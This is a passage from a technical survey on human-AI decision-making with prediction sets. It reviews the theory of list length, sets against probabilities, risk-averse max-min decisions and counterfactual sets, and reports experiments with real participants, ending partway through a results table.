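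The simulations favoured the greedy method because it had access to the exact model that generated the simulated person's choices. De Toni and colleagues compared that model with real people using conformal sets on the images at noise level 110. The model tended to overestimate their accuracy, although its predictions rose and fell with α in much the same way as their actual accuracy. The simulations also had no router, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain over the classifier required sets of intermediate length and how much would have come from giving the right cases to the person.

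## Theory on list length, displayed probabilities and attitude to risk

Building the best prediction sets requires a record of the person's mistakes, which many designers lack. For a list of fixed length, the designer only has to choose the number of labels, k. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) shows how k affects a team whose members both make random mistakes.

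### How long a fixed list should be

In their model, an algorithm and a person each rank the same n labels. The algorithm passes on its top k, and the person picks the one they ranked highest. This is strict use, so the algorithm again decides alone when the list has one label, and the person decides alone when it has all n.

Both rankings are noisy versions of one correct order, which has the true label first. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, the probability of a ranking is proportional to

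exp(−φ · d)

where d is the number of pairs of labels in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. A higher φ makes badly scrambled rankings rarer.

For example, the correct order of three labels for a photo of a dog might be dog, wolf, coyote. If each additional misordered pair halves the probability of a ranking, then φ = .69.

| Ranking | Misordered pairs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf, coyote | 0 | 8/21 |
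| dog, coyote, wolf | 1 | 4/21 |
| wolf, dog, coyote | 1 | 4/21 |
| wolf, coyote, dog | 2 | 2/21 |
| coyote, dog, wolf | 2 | 2/21 |
| coyote, wolf, dog | 3 | 1/21 |

Dog comes first with probability 12/21, so either partner alone is right 57.1% of the time. Now let the algorithm pass on two labels. It drops coyote with probability 12/21, wolf with probability 6/21 and dog with probability 3/21. The person ranks dog above wolf with probability 14/21 and above coyote with probability 16/21. Team accuracy is therefore

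(12/21)(14/21) + (6/21)(16/21) = 59.9%

The person corrects the algorithm's answer in 20.0% of cases, where the algorithm ranked dog second, and replaces a right answer with a wrong one in 17.2%, where it ranked dog first. The difference is the gain of 2.7 points.

Donahue and colleagues prove that, for any number of labels above two, a list of two labels always makes the team more accurate than either partner if the two rankings are independent and equally accurate. The proof matches every case where the person corrects the algorithm's wrong first choice with a case where the person rejects a correct one, by swapping the true label with the algorithm's first choice in both rankings. When the list has two labels, the swap removes exactly one misordered pair from the algorithm's ranking and adds at least one to the person's. The wrong rejection is therefore never more likely than the correction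 it is matched with, and is sometimes less likely. On a longer list, the swap can remove several misordered pairs from the algorithm's ranking, so the argument no longer holds.

The theorem guarantees a gain from two labels, but it doesn't make two the best length. Applying the model to four labels, with φ fixed at .69 for the algorithm and set to .69, .92 or 1.39 for the person, gives these team accuracies:

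| Labels on the list | Person equally accurate | Person somewhat better | Person much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (algorithm alone) | .533 | .533 | .533 |
| 2 | .575 | .618 | .685 |
| 3 | .559 | .626 | .736 |
| 4 (person alone) | .533 | .616 | .753 |

The better the person is relative to the algorithm, the longer the list should be, until the algorithm's filtering only does harm.

Donahue and colleagues show that, with three labels and a list of two, a pair of unequal partners does better when the more accurate one picks from the list instead of making it. A good algorithm already includes the true label nearly always, so improving it adds little, whereas a more accurate person picks the true label more often when it is listed. For the same reason, the range of accuracies in which both partners gain is lopsided. According to their formulas, an algorithm that is right 90% of the time alone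 can help a person who is right up to 93.5% of the time, but a person who is right 90% of the time can help an algorithm only if it is right less than about 90.7% of the time. The model therefore implies that a hospital whose classifier clearly outperforms its doctors would gain little from a fixed shortlist, unless the doctors' errors have some structure that the model leaves out.

The results don't seem to depend on the Mallows model. Donahue and colleagues also ran simulations with a random-utility model, in which each partner sees every label's true value plus normally distributed noise and ranks the labels accordingly. As before, with ten labels and a list of two, equally accurate partners always gained, and the range of gains extended further when the person was the better partner.

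The independence of the person's ranking from the algorithm's matters much more. A person who sees the algorithm's order before forming their own may anchor on it, shifting their ranking toward the algorithm's. Donahue and colleagues model this with a weight w between 0 and 1. The person's ranking depends on (1 − w) times its distance from the correct order plus w times its distance from the algorithm's order. At w = 1, the person treats the algorithm's order as the truth and adds only noise. The team is then less accurate than the algorithm alone for every list that has at least two labels and omits at least one, however skilled the person or the algorithm is.

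In the three-label example, accuracy falls from 59.9% with no anchoring to 53.8% at w = .5 and 47.6% at w = 1. Both anchored values are below the 57.1% that either partner achieves alone. In simulations with five labels, the team could still gain if the anchoring was weak or the list was short, but with strong anchoring the best list had one label. Listing the labels alphabetically would remove one source of anchoring, but not the overlap in errors that arises when both partners learned from the same evidence.

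### When the length should vary

A list of two labels was too long for photo A and too short for photo C. In *Classification Under Ambiguity*, Lorieul, Joly and Shasha (2021) asked when varying the length helps if the average stays the same. Their alternative to top-k, average-k, shows every label whose probability exceeds a threshold, which the designer sets so that the lists contain k labels on average. Conformal prediction instead fixes the coverage and lets the average length vary.

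If the probabilities are correct, average-k never has lower coverage than top-k, because a top-k list is one way to show k labels on average. Whether average-k has higher coverage depends on the mix of cases. Suppose half of all photos are like one of the three running examples and half are like another.

| Mix of photos | Top-2 coverage | Average-2 coverage | Average-2 lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
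| A and C | .780 | .895 | 1 and 3 |
| A and B | .940 | .955 | 1 and 3 |
| B and C | .740 | .740 | 2 and 2 |

With photos A and C, average-2 drops wolf from photo A, where its probability is .03, and adds coyote to photo C, where its probability is .26. The total number of labels stays the same, and coverage rises by half the difference between the two probabilities. The same trade between A and B raises coverage less, because the added label has a probability of only .06. Photos B and C also differ a good deal in how ambiguous they are, but no trade between them helps because the second label on either photo is more probable than the third label on the other.

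Lorieul and colleagues prove that this is the general condition. Top-k is as good as average-k exactly when a single threshold separates the k-th and (k + 1)-th probabilities on all cases. Variation in ambiguity is not enough by itself, and its variance is the wrong thing to measure. What counts is how often, and by how much, the (k + 1)-th label on one case is more probable than the k-th label on another. They call this the straddle strength:

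E[ max(0, pₖ₊₁(X) − pₖ(X′)) ]

Here X and X′ are two cases drawn independently. The gain in coverage is at least this large. For the mix of A and C, the formula gives one quarter of .23, or .058, and the actual gain is .115.

Adding a label to the list for a hard case means removing one from the list for an easy case, so average-2 lists do much better than top-2 lists only when both kinds of case are common. In one of the paper's examples, a third of cases have one possible label, a third have two equally likely labels and a third have three. Top-2 lists miss the true label in 11% of cases, while average-2 lists never miss it. If the one-label cases shrink to 3% of the total and two-label cases make up the difference, average-2 lists miss it in 10% of cases.

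Real classifiers only estimate the probabilities, and average-k relies on these estimates more heavily than top-k does, because it compares scores across cases as well as within each one. Average-k still made fewer errors in experiments by Lorieul and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-44, a 2016 network design, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Averaged over all list lengths from one to ten, top-k lists missed the true label 1.28% of the time and average-k lists 0.88%. Average-k also did better on pictures of clothing, and its lead was widest with only 195 training images.

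These results concern coverage and need not hold for accuracy under strict use. For example, a person might pick the true label from 98% of the two-label lists that contain it but from only 60% of such three-label lists. On photos A and C, team accuracy is then .764 with top-2 and .727 with average-2, even though average-2 has much higher coverage. With the success rates of .9 and .8 used earlier, average-2 is more accurate, at .811 compared with .702 for top-2. Only experiments can show which pair of success rates is more typical.

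### Sets compared with probabilities

Under lenient use, a set only provides information, and a list of all the labels with their probabilities provides more. A person can work out the set from the probabilities and the threshold, but cannot work out the probabilities from the set.

Hullman and colleagues provide a framework that makes the comparison exact. A decision-maker receives a signal V, takes an action a and suffers a loss L(a, Y) that depends on the true label. An ideal reasoner, who knows how signals and labels go together, achieves an expected loss of

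R(V) = E[ minₐ E( L(a, Y) | V ) ]

The value of a signal is how much it reduces the reasoner's loss compared with having no signal. Let p be the list of probabilities and C the set computed from it. A reasoner who sees p can compute C and then apply any rule for acting on C. So the lowest expected loss achievable with p is no higher than with C, or R(p) ≤ R(C), whatever the loss function.

Showing the set without the probabilities can lower the reasoner's accuracy. Suppose the probabilities for a fourth photo are .38 for dog, .52 for wolf, .06 for coyote and .04 for fox. The conformal set with α = .2 is "dog, wolf" for both this photo and photo B. If the two photos are equally common and the reasoner sees only the set, the best policy is to answer "wolf" every time, which is right with probability .46. With the probabilities, the reasoner answers "dog" for photo B and "wolf" for the fourth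 photo, and is right with probability .51.

If accuracy is the goal and the person has no information that the classifier lacks, an ideal reasoner needs only the top label, so a single recommendation would do just as well as a longer display. Hullman and colleagues expect automation to give the best decisions in that situation. Longer displays become useful when some errors are worse than others or when the person has additional information.

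Private information makes probabilities harder to use, but they are still more informative than a set. Suppose the person looking at photo B also heard the animal howl, and a wolf is four times as likely as a dog to make that sound, whatever the photo looks like. Multiplying wolf's .40 by four gives 1.60, against .50 for dog, so wolf is now more than three times as likely as dog. The set shows that wolf is a serious candidate but gives no probabilities to update. Someone who answered "dog" because of the .50, without accounting for the howl, would do worse than with the howl alone. Hullman and colleagues stress this danger, since a probability can be perfectly calibrated for the photo and still be wrong for a person who knows more.

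Three things can still give sets an advantage: limited attention, unreliable scores, or a goal other than the best average result.

The most obvious reason a set might help is that it saves attention. Weighing 1,000 labels takes effort, so someone may sensibly check only a few. Hullman and colleagues describe this with the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the value of information against the effort of processing it. A set does the first round of narrowing for them. In a 2024 blog post, *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, Jessica Hullman adds that a hurried doctor might notice a condition on the list that they would otherwise have overlooked, though irrelevant labels might equally distract them. This argument supports short displays in general, including a top-5 list or a list of the five highest probabilities. Sets have the further advantage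 of directing the saved effort to ambiguous cases, which is worthwhile when ambiguity varies in the way Lorieul and colleagues describe.

Unreliable scores weaken the premise of the information argument. A conformal set uses evidence from the calibration cases that a list of raw scores lacks. Calibrating every label's probability is also hard, because the data required grows exponentially with the number of labels. The CIFAR-10 network's scores were overconfident, and the best correction was to divide its outputs by about 2.3 before converting them to probabilities. The same correction applied to photo A would lower the probability of dog from .95 to .67. Yet correcting the network's scores changed the average-k error only from 0.88% to 0.87%. The uncorrected probabilities would have badly misled a reader about how sure to be, whereas the lists were already nearly as good as they could get.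 A designer with calibration data can, however, use it to correct the scores before displaying them.

### No single right way to use a set

Someone with no private information has an obvious rule for using calibrated probabilities, which is to act as if they are true. Hullman and colleagues argue that prediction sets have no such rule, because a set doesn't show which of its members are more likely. They list several sensible ways to respond to a set and work through an example in which the labels A, B and C have overall frequencies of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The system shows the set {B, C}, with 95% coverage.

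One person might use the set to check prior beliefs. They give 95% to the set and divide it between B and C in proportion to their overall frequencies, so B gets 63%, C gets 32% and A keeps 5%. Another might rule out A and give B and C 50% each. A third might have seen enough past cases to know how often each label is true when this set appears, and those frequencies could be almost anything. A fourth might suspect a label outside the set because it closely resembles one in the set. If C is a disease that deserves treatment whenever its probability exceeds 40%, the second person treats and the first doesn't.

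Someone who learned the frequencies for each set would do at least as well as someone using any other strategy, but few people see enough cases to learn them when there are many labels. The other strategies have no fixed ranking, and in some settings they can do worse than ignoring the set and relying on the overall frequencies. The result of an experiment that compares sets with another display therefore depends partly on the strategies its participants used, and may not hold for people who read sets differently.

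### Sets for a cautious decision-maker

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, offer a reply for one kind of user. They agree that calibrated probabilities suit a risk-neutral person, who wants the highest average utility. A risk-averse person wants a floor instead, a level ν(x) that the utility u of the chosen action will reach with high probability:

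P( u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) ) ≥ 1 − α

The aim is to make this floor as high as possible on average. For someone who has only a set C, the recommended action is

a(C) = argmaxₐ min over y in C of u(a, y)

The max-min rule chooses the action whose worst result, across all the labels in the set, is best. The actual result can fall below this floor only when the set misses the true label, which happens at most a fraction α of the time. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below .5, no other rule guarantees a higher floor to someone who knows only the sets and their average coverage.

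Their chest X-ray test applies the rule to four diagnoses and four actions, with utilities from 0 to 10. Suppose that the set for one patient is "normal, COVID-19", and that a calibrated classifier gives these diagnoses probabilities of 90% and 10%.

| Action | If normal | If COVID-19 | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.1 |
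| Quarantine | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2.8 |
| More tests | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

The risk-neutral choice is to do nothing. The max-min choice is to order more tests, which guarantees at least 4 if the set is right. The max-min choice would stay the same if the probabilities changed but the set did not.

A second theorem shows that even someone who knew the full distribution of labels could not achieve a higher average floor than the max-min rule does with well-designed sets. A risk-averse person therefore loses nothing when the probabilities are reduced to a set. But the sets have to be designed around that person's utilities, and in general no threshold on an ordinary conformal score will produce them. The theorem also does not show that sets are better than probabilities. The method that Kiyani and colleagues propose derives its sets from the classifier's probabilities, so an ideal reasoner with accurate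 probabilities could derive them too.

In the test, a computer chose the actions. Acting on calibrated probabilities gave the highest average utility but meant doing nothing for more than 60% of the COVID-19 patients. The risk-averse method with α = .02 reduced that share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. For film recommendations, with α = .05, it recommended 75% fewer disliked films and lowered average utility by 15%.

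Part of this contrast comes from the utilities. The table scores leaving COVID-19 untreated at 0, only 4 points below ordering needless tests for a healthy patient. If a hospital scores the first mistake at −100 instead, the average for doing nothing falls from 9.0 to −1.0, and a risk-neutral doctor orders tests too. The utilities can therefore include caution about a particular error, and probabilities then work well. The case for sets is strongest for people who want a guaranteed minimum for its own sake, or who cannot estimate the probabilities reliably. Hullman and colleagues think this may describe some medical decisions but not every use of a set.

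The max-min rule is also of little use in the task that most experiments use, where the person names a label and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With two or more labels in the set, every answer has a worst case of 0, so the rule ranks them all equally. Applying the formula of Kiyani and colleagues for the best sets to this scoring gives sets that contain either one label or all of them. A router uses the same two kinds of set, so their theory favours a form of deferral for someone who cares about a floor on accuracy.

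A different objection is that caution matters less when mistakes can be corrected. The computer scientist Ben Recht argued that single predictions are enough for nearly optimal decisions if people can act again after a bad outcome. Jessica Hullman replies in a post that a doctor still has to decide at each point with the information available then. Treatments also differ in how easily they can be undone, so Recht's argument is stronger for some decisions than for others.

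### When the action changes the outcome

Recht also raised the problem that decisions based on predictions often change the distribution the predictions came from. Unlike naming the animal in a photo, choosing a drug affects the outcome being predicted, so a single set of possible outcomes can't describe a patient whose drug hasn't been chosen yet.

Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, extend the risk-averse theory to this situation. Their system produces one set for each action, C(x, a), containing the outcomes to expect if the person takes that action. The max-min rule becomes

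a(x) = argmaxₐ min over y in C(x, a) of u(a, y)

Even if each of these sets has 90% coverage, the set for the chosen action can have lower coverage, because the rule favours actions whose sets look good, and some look good only because they leave out a bad outcome. Suppose there are two drugs, and each drug's set is too optimistic for a different 10% of patients. If the rule picks the overrated drug for all of those patients, the chosen drug's set fails for 20% of patients. With ten drugs, each overrated for a different tenth of patients, the chosen drug's set could fail for every patient, although each drug's set has 90% coverage.

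Zheng and Jin therefore require coverage for the outcome of the action the sets lead the person to choose, a condition they call policy-coupled coverage. Under that condition, the max-min rule again gives the best guaranteed floor, and well-designed sets again lose nothing compared with optimising the decisions directly. To achieve this coverage, they split past records into three parts, using the first to train a model of outcomes, the second to choose which action to recommend for each kind of case, and the third to calibrate the sets. The calibration uses only records in which the action taken matches the recommended one, and gives more weight to those whose action was rarely taken in similar cases. In simulations and on data from an email-marketing experiment, this method gave higher utility than existing methods while keeping the promised coverage.

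The method needs records of past actions and a good estimate of how likely each action was at the time. Randomised trials provide both, but ordinary hospital records often don't allow a good estimate, because doctors choose treatments partly for reasons nobody writes down.

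## Simulations and a large study with forced choice from the set

In principle, strict prediction sets can do at least as well as full automation, fixed lists or deferral. How well they do in practice depends on how often people pick the true label from a shorter list. The first estimates of this came from simulated people. In a later study, thousands of real people chose labels from such sets.

### Tuned sets and a simulated person

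Straitouri and colleagues ran their main simulation on CIFAR-10H, a 2019 dataset with about 50 human answers for each of 10,000 small CIFAR-10 photographs. They used three image classifiers published in 2016 and 2017. The people who labelled the photographs had worked without prediction sets, so the researchers used the confusion matrix and multinomial logit model described earlier to predict how they would have answered from a set.

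Their search for the best error rate, α, used two separate groups of 1,500 photographs.

1. Compute the conformal scores of the first group. Each score is a possible threshold, so there are 1,500 thresholds to compare.
2. For each threshold, build prediction sets for the second group.
3. Use the logit model to estimate the chance that the person picks the true label from each set, counting it as 0 if the set omits that label.
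4. Average these chances, subtract a margin for sampling error and keep the threshold with the highest result.

The margin is

√( ln(m/δ) / 2m )

where m is the number of photographs in each group and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With m = 1,500 and δ = .1, the margin is 5.7 percentage points. It is the same for every threshold, so it doesn't affect the choice. It does determine the guarantee, which is that the chosen threshold is within twice the margin of the best one with 90% probability. A guarantee of 11 points is loose when every accuracy in the test is above 90%, and it holds only if the logit model describes people correctly. In the simulations, though, the chosen threshold did almost as well as the best one.

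On the remaining photographs, a person working alone was right about 94.7% of the time. The other accuracies were as follows.

| Classifier | Classifier alone | Person with best top-k list | Person with tuned conformal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | .928 | .967 | .987 |
| PreResNet-110 | .944 | .972 | .989 |
| DenseNet | .964 | .980 | .990 |

Both kinds of list achieved complementarity with all three classifiers, and the conformal sets led to at most half as many errors as the best top-k lists. The gain over the classifier alone shrank as the classifier improved, from 5.9 points with ResNet-110 to 2.6 with DenseNet.

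The conformal sets contained close to one label on average, which helps to explain their lead. The classifier in effect decided most photographs by itself, and the person had a choice only when the classifier was uncertain. A top-k list with two or more labels makes the person choose every time, even on photographs that the classifier would almost certainly get right. Much of the lead over top-k may therefore come from automating the easy cases. A router could also do this, but the simulations did not include one.

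### How far to trust the simulated person

Straitouri and colleagues tested what happens when a person's relative preference between two labels depends on which other labels are shown, a dependence the logit model rules out. They still chose α with the logit model, but for the simulated person they moved a share p of the removed labels' probability onto the wrong labels still in the set.

The person in the earlier example sees a dog and, unaided, answers dog 70% of the time, wolf 20%, coyote 5% and fox 5%. The set is "dog, wolf". With p = 0, the model predicts a success rate of .70/.90, or 78%. With p = .5, half of the 10% that went to coyote and fox goes to wolf, and the predicted rate is .70/.95, or 74%. With p = 1, all of that 10% goes to wolf, and the predicted rate is 70%, the same as without the set.

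Even at p = 1, the simulated person gained from the correct singletons. But this test covers only people who get less help than the model predicts from a shorter list, not people whose answers the list makes worse, such as someone who would have said "dog" but starts to doubt it after seeing "wolf" beside it.

The model also simulates the person's answer from only the true label and the set, not the photograph. A blurred dog that confuses the classifier would probably confuse people too, yet the simulated person handles it as well as any other dog. This makes the person's and classifier's errors more independent than they are likely to be in reality. Straitouri and colleagues partly corrected this by giving the person separate confusion matrices for easy, medium and hard photographs. Accuracy with conformal sets fell only slightly, to .981, .983 and .987, but the error rate with ResNet-110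 rose by almost half, from 1.3% to 1.9%.

The same researchers also created artificial tasks with ten labels, which let them vary the skill of both partners. The table gives team accuracy with tuned conformal sets.

| Person alone | Classifier .3 | Classifier .5 | Classifier .7 | Classifier .9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .3 | .41 | .58 | .75 | .91 |
| .5 | .55 | .68 | .80 | .93 |
| .7 | .72 | .79 | .87 | .95 |
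| .9 | .90 | .91 | .95 | .98 |

As in the theory of fixed lists, partners of similar skill gained the most. Two partners who were each right 50% of the time were right 68% of the time together, but a person who was right 90% of the time gained nothing from a classifier that was right 30% of the time.

The gains also grew with the number of labels. A simulated person and a classifier, each with an accuracy of .5, together reached .80 with 50 labels and .83 with 100. This may not carry over to real tasks, because the simulated person's mistakes were spread almost evenly over the wrong labels, so a short set ruled out nearly all of them. Real mistakes tend to involve a few similar labels, such as dog and wolf, and a classifier that confuses the same labels will often leave both in the set.

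### Real people choosing from sets

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez then replaced the simulated person with 2,751 participants recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The participants were not specialists, although the paper calls them experts. They classified the 1,200 distorted photographs of animals and everyday objects that De Toni and colleagues also used, at the second-highest of the four noise levels. The classifier, a fine-tuned VGG-19, was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for people working alone.

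With 16 possible labels, each photograph has 16 possible nonempty conformal sets, which contain the top label, the top two, and so on up to the full list. The questionnaires covered all 19,200 pairs of photograph and set and produced 194,407 answers. The researchers could therefore work out how accurate people would be at any value of α without running a new experiment for each value.

The researchers first checked whether smaller sets make the choice easier. A small set contains the true label only when the classifier ranks that label highly, and such photographs may also be easier for people. To account for this, the researchers sorted the photographs into five groups by how often participants got them right, and looked only at sets that contained the true label. In the three harder groups, both the more accurate and the less accurate half of the participants did better with smaller sets.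 On the easiest photographs, people were almost always right whatever the size of the set.

This supports the main premise of strict sets, at least on average, but there were too few answers to check it for individual photographs. The researchers' search method needs the stronger assumption mentioned earlier, that the pattern holds for every answer. No experiment can test that directly, because a person can't answer the same question afresh under two conditions.

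The system starts its search with the middle threshold. If the person picks the true label, they would also have picked it from every smaller set that contains it. If the set contains the true label and they pick another, they would also have missed it in every larger set. Sets without the true label always lead to a wrong choice. Each answer thus shows the result for at least about half of the remaining thresholds, and the system repeats the step with the rest. It drops a threshold once the data show that another is better.

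The standard measure of such a search is its regret, the number of correct answers lost by not using the best threshold from the start. With m thresholds and a planned total of T answers, the bound on expected regret after t answers falls from the order of √(m · t · log T) to √(log m · t · log T). Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also deliberately broke the assumption by shuffling right and wrong answers among the sets that contained the true label. Even when they did this for every photograph, the threshold found by one version of the search gave an accuracy only 3.8% below the best.

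Thresholds learned from real answers did clearly better than the one chosen with the logit model, so simulating people with that model was not a reliable way to find the best α for this task. This fits De Toni and colleagues' finding that the same model overestimated people's accuracy.

### Why strict use won

The lenient version of the questionnaire added an "Other" option, which let participants name a label outside the set, although the instructions encouraged them to stay within it. When a set was empty, both versions offered all 16 labels.

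Strict use was more accurate at every competitive value of α. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) counts the strict system among those that achieve complementarity, so people using it also did better than the classifier. At very high values of α, where most sets are empty, the accuracy of both versions approached that of people working alone.

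Only lenient users can answer correctly when the set omits the true label, but they also sometimes choose a label outside the set when the true label is in it. Under lenient use, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez always found fewer cases where the set lacked the true label and the person chose it anyway than cases where the set contained the true label and the person answered incorrectly.

This count overstates the harm from leaving the set. Some of those wrong answers were other labels inside the set, and strict use would not have prevented them. A better comparison would count only the people who chose "Other" when the true label was in the set. The direct comparison of accuracy doesn't have this problem, so strict use still has the advantage, even if the cause is less certain.

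The study may also underestimate how well lenient use works. In a working system, a short list means that the classifier is fairly sure, and people could learn to trust short lists more than long ones. The questionnaires included lists of every length for every photograph, so across the study a list's length did not show how sure the classifier was. Participants who distrusted a singleton were often right. This matters less under strict use, because nobody has to decide whether to trust the set.

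### What the released answers could show

The study shows that strict sets beat lenient ones, but it doesn't directly compare sets with a single recommendation, a top-k list or deferral, because it had no separate groups for them.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez released all the answers as ImageNet16H-PS, so the data can be used for comparisons beyond the original one. The sets are nested in the order of the classifier's scores, so a set of three labels is also a top-3 list, and averaging the accuracy of strict answers to these sets gives an estimate for strict top-3 lists. Researchers can also simulate a router that uses the classifier's top label for some photographs and people's answers to the full list for the rest. Lenient answers to one-label sets are similar to answers given after a single recommendation.

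The strict results already include one form of deferral. A high enough α produces only singletons and empty sets, as with the three photos at α = .3. Since people saw all the labels whenever the set was empty, the system amounted to rejection learning at those values of α.

Any such replay relies on the assumption, discussed earlier, that people's answers don't depend on the policy that produced the set. This assumption is more likely to hold for strict use than for lenient use, where people's trust in the system affects whether they choose from the set.

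In *Should I stay or should I show?* (September 2026), Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues used the lenient answers in a partial replay to find out when a system should show a set or nothing. For each photograph, they took the answer of the participant who had seen a set of the length that a given α would produce. Accuracy without a set was 77.2% on their test images, based on a separate study of the same photographs.

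| α | Mean set length | Sets with one label | Sets with all 16 labels | Accuracy with sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | 1.64 | 67.0% | 0.2% | about 85.5% |
| .02 | 3.75 | 61.3% | 14.1% | about 80.5% |
| .01 | 6.05 | 55.3% | 32.3% | about 80.5% |

Raising the coverage target from 95% to 99% lowered accuracy by about five points, because almost a third of the sets then contained every label and gave no help. With roughly 240 test images and one answer for each, these figures are uncertain by two or three points. The 85.5% is therefore not clearly different from the classifier's own accuracy of 84.8%, and is little evidence that lenient use achieves complementarity.

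The replay also tests the theory's assumption that showing the full list is equivalent to giving no advice. On the same images, people who saw all 16 labels as their prediction set were right 77.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for people who had no set. The assumption seems sound, at least for a list this short.

Giacchetta and colleagues then trained a policy to show sets only where they were likely to help. In the replay, showing sets for at most 70% of images did slightly better than showing them for all. In a new experiment, 273 participants each classified 20 images, with help available for either 6 or 14 of them. Participants were right 80% of the time if the policy decided when to show them sets, compared with 77% if they decided when to ask.

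Participants in the policy group picked a label from the set 91% of the time. If the classifier's top label had replaced their answer whenever they saw a set, accuracy would have been 82%. The two-point difference from their actual accuracy could be due to chance (p = .058), but on sets with one label, the classifier's answer was significantly more accurate. This agrees with the earlier finding that people lose accuracy when they may overrule the set. The experiment had no strict group and didn't compare sets with top-k lists or deferral.

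### Narrowing the choice in a sequence of decisions

Straitouri and colleagues (2025) asked whether strict sets also help when each decision affects the next. They recruited 1,600 people through Prolific, who played 16,000 games in which they fought a wildfire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, and the other burning tiles can spread fire to their healthy neighbours. A tile burns for three steps unless the player puts it out. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

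The AI was a deep Q-network, a neural network trained through repeated play to estimate the long-run value of each action. The system rescaled these values so that the best available action scored 1 and the worst 0. It then let the player choose among the actions that scored within ε of the best. If four burning tiles scored 1, .95, .70 and 0, setting ε to .1 would let the player choose either of the first two. The AI in effect plays alone at ε = 0, and the player may choose any burning tile at ε = 1.

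These sets serve the same purpose as conformal sets, since the player has a real choice only when the AI rates several actions almost equally, but they aren't conformal and don't guarantee coverage. The system also added a small random boost to the score of every action except the best. This makes the average result change smoothly with ε, so a search can test a few values, discard the ranges that perform badly and look more closely at the rest.

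At the best setting, with ε around .1, players earned a reward 29.65% higher than people playing without support and 2.31% higher than the AI playing alone. The reward drops by a point for every tile that catches fire, so these percentages roughly match the reduction in tiles lost. By that estimate, the AI alone lost about 28% fewer tiles than people without support, and nearly all of the improvement came from the AI. The human contribution was small but statistically significant (p = .01), and it came from players who were much worse than the AI when they played alone.

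The researchers chose the best value of ε using the same games they used to measure its advantage, so the 2.31% may be somewhat too high. But several other values also beat the AI, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice. All the supported players had to choose from the set, so the experiment doesn't show whether strict use was better than optional advice. It also didn't test fixed-length lists or a router that gave some moves entirely to the AI and others entirely to the player. A router would be an important comparison because the AI was already deciding alone whenever one action scored far above the others.

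## Experiments comparing prediction sets with three-item lists

Neither the study with 2,751 participants nor the wildfire game had a group that used a fixed-length list, so they can't show whether a varying length helps. Cresswell and colleagues tested this directly in a preregistered randomised trial. They studied lenient use, with every label on the screen.

The trial had three tasks:

- **ObjectNet:** Participants named the household objects described earlier, in 20 classes. Each photograph appeared for only 0.22 seconds, to make the task harder. The classifier was a large version of CLIP, a 2021 model that had no training on this collection.
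- **GoEmotions:** Participants read comments from the website Reddit and chose one of ten sentiments, such as admiration, annoyance or optimism. The classifier was RoBERTa-Base, a 2019 language model fine-tuned on other comments from the same collection.
- **Few-NERD:** Participants read a sentence from Wikipedia with one name highlighted and chose among 20 types of name, such as politician, sports team or body of water. The classifier was a larger RoBERTa model, also fine-tuned on the collection.

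On each task, one group had no help, one saw top-3 lists and one saw conformal sets. The trial had 450 participants from Prolific, 50 in each of the nine groups. They practised on 20 examples, then classified 100 photographs or 50 pieces of text. They saw the right answer after every response and earned a small bonus for accuracy.

### Matching the coverage

Cresswell and colleagues wanted the three-item lists and the conformal sets to contain the right answer equally often, because a difference there could by itself explain any difference in people's accuracy. They first fixed k at 3 and found that the top-3 lists missed the true label on 6.5% of the calibration cases for the photographs, 8.5% for the comments and 2.1% for the names. They then used these figures as the error rates, α, for the conformal sets.

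| Task | Top label right | Top-3 coverage | Conformal coverage | Mean conformal set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| GoEmotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Few-NERD | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

The conformal sets and the lists included the true label at similar but not identical rates. On GoEmotions, the sets missed it 2.6 percentage points more often. This difference works against the sets, so it can't explain an advantage for them.

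Although coverage is nearly equal, the conformal sets are shorter on average than the three-item lists, and their length varies by case. Whether either difference matters depends on the reader. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme readers. One always finds the true label if the set contains it, so this reader's accuracy equals coverage and would be the same for any two displays with equal coverage. The other picks a label from the set at random, and becomes more accurate whenever a list gets shorter but keeps the true label. On GoEmotions, the first reader would score 94.4% with the top-3 lists and the second 31.5%. Real participants scored 55.4%, which left plenty of room for shorter lists to improve their accuracy.

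The design can't separate the effect of shorter sets from the effect of sets that vary in length, because varying the length allows the sets to be shorter at the same coverage. A fixed list of two labels would also be short, but it would omit the correct label more often.

The trial also doesn't compare each display at its best. The conformal sets' error rate was matched to that of the top-3 lists, whereas Straitouri and colleagues tuned it in their simulations to make people as accurate as possible. The coverage target of almost 98% on Few-NERD is high, and in the replay by Giacchetta and colleagues, people did worse with 99% coverage than with 95%. Top-2 lists might also have done better than top-3 lists.

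Participants also read a statement of coverage, which on one GoEmotions screen was "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of". This wording makes it easy to misread average coverage in the way Hullman and colleagues warn against, because a participant who took it literally would have trusted the best and worst sets equally. The suggested labels did not show the classifier's ranking, which removed one source of the anchoring that Donahue and colleagues modelled.

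### Accuracy, speed and reliance

On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with top-3 lists. The table gives the p-value for that comparison, followed by effect sizes for all three pairs of groups.

| Task | p, sets against lists | Effect, sets against lists | Effect, sets against no help | Effect, lists against no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | .01 | .5 | .8 | .3 |
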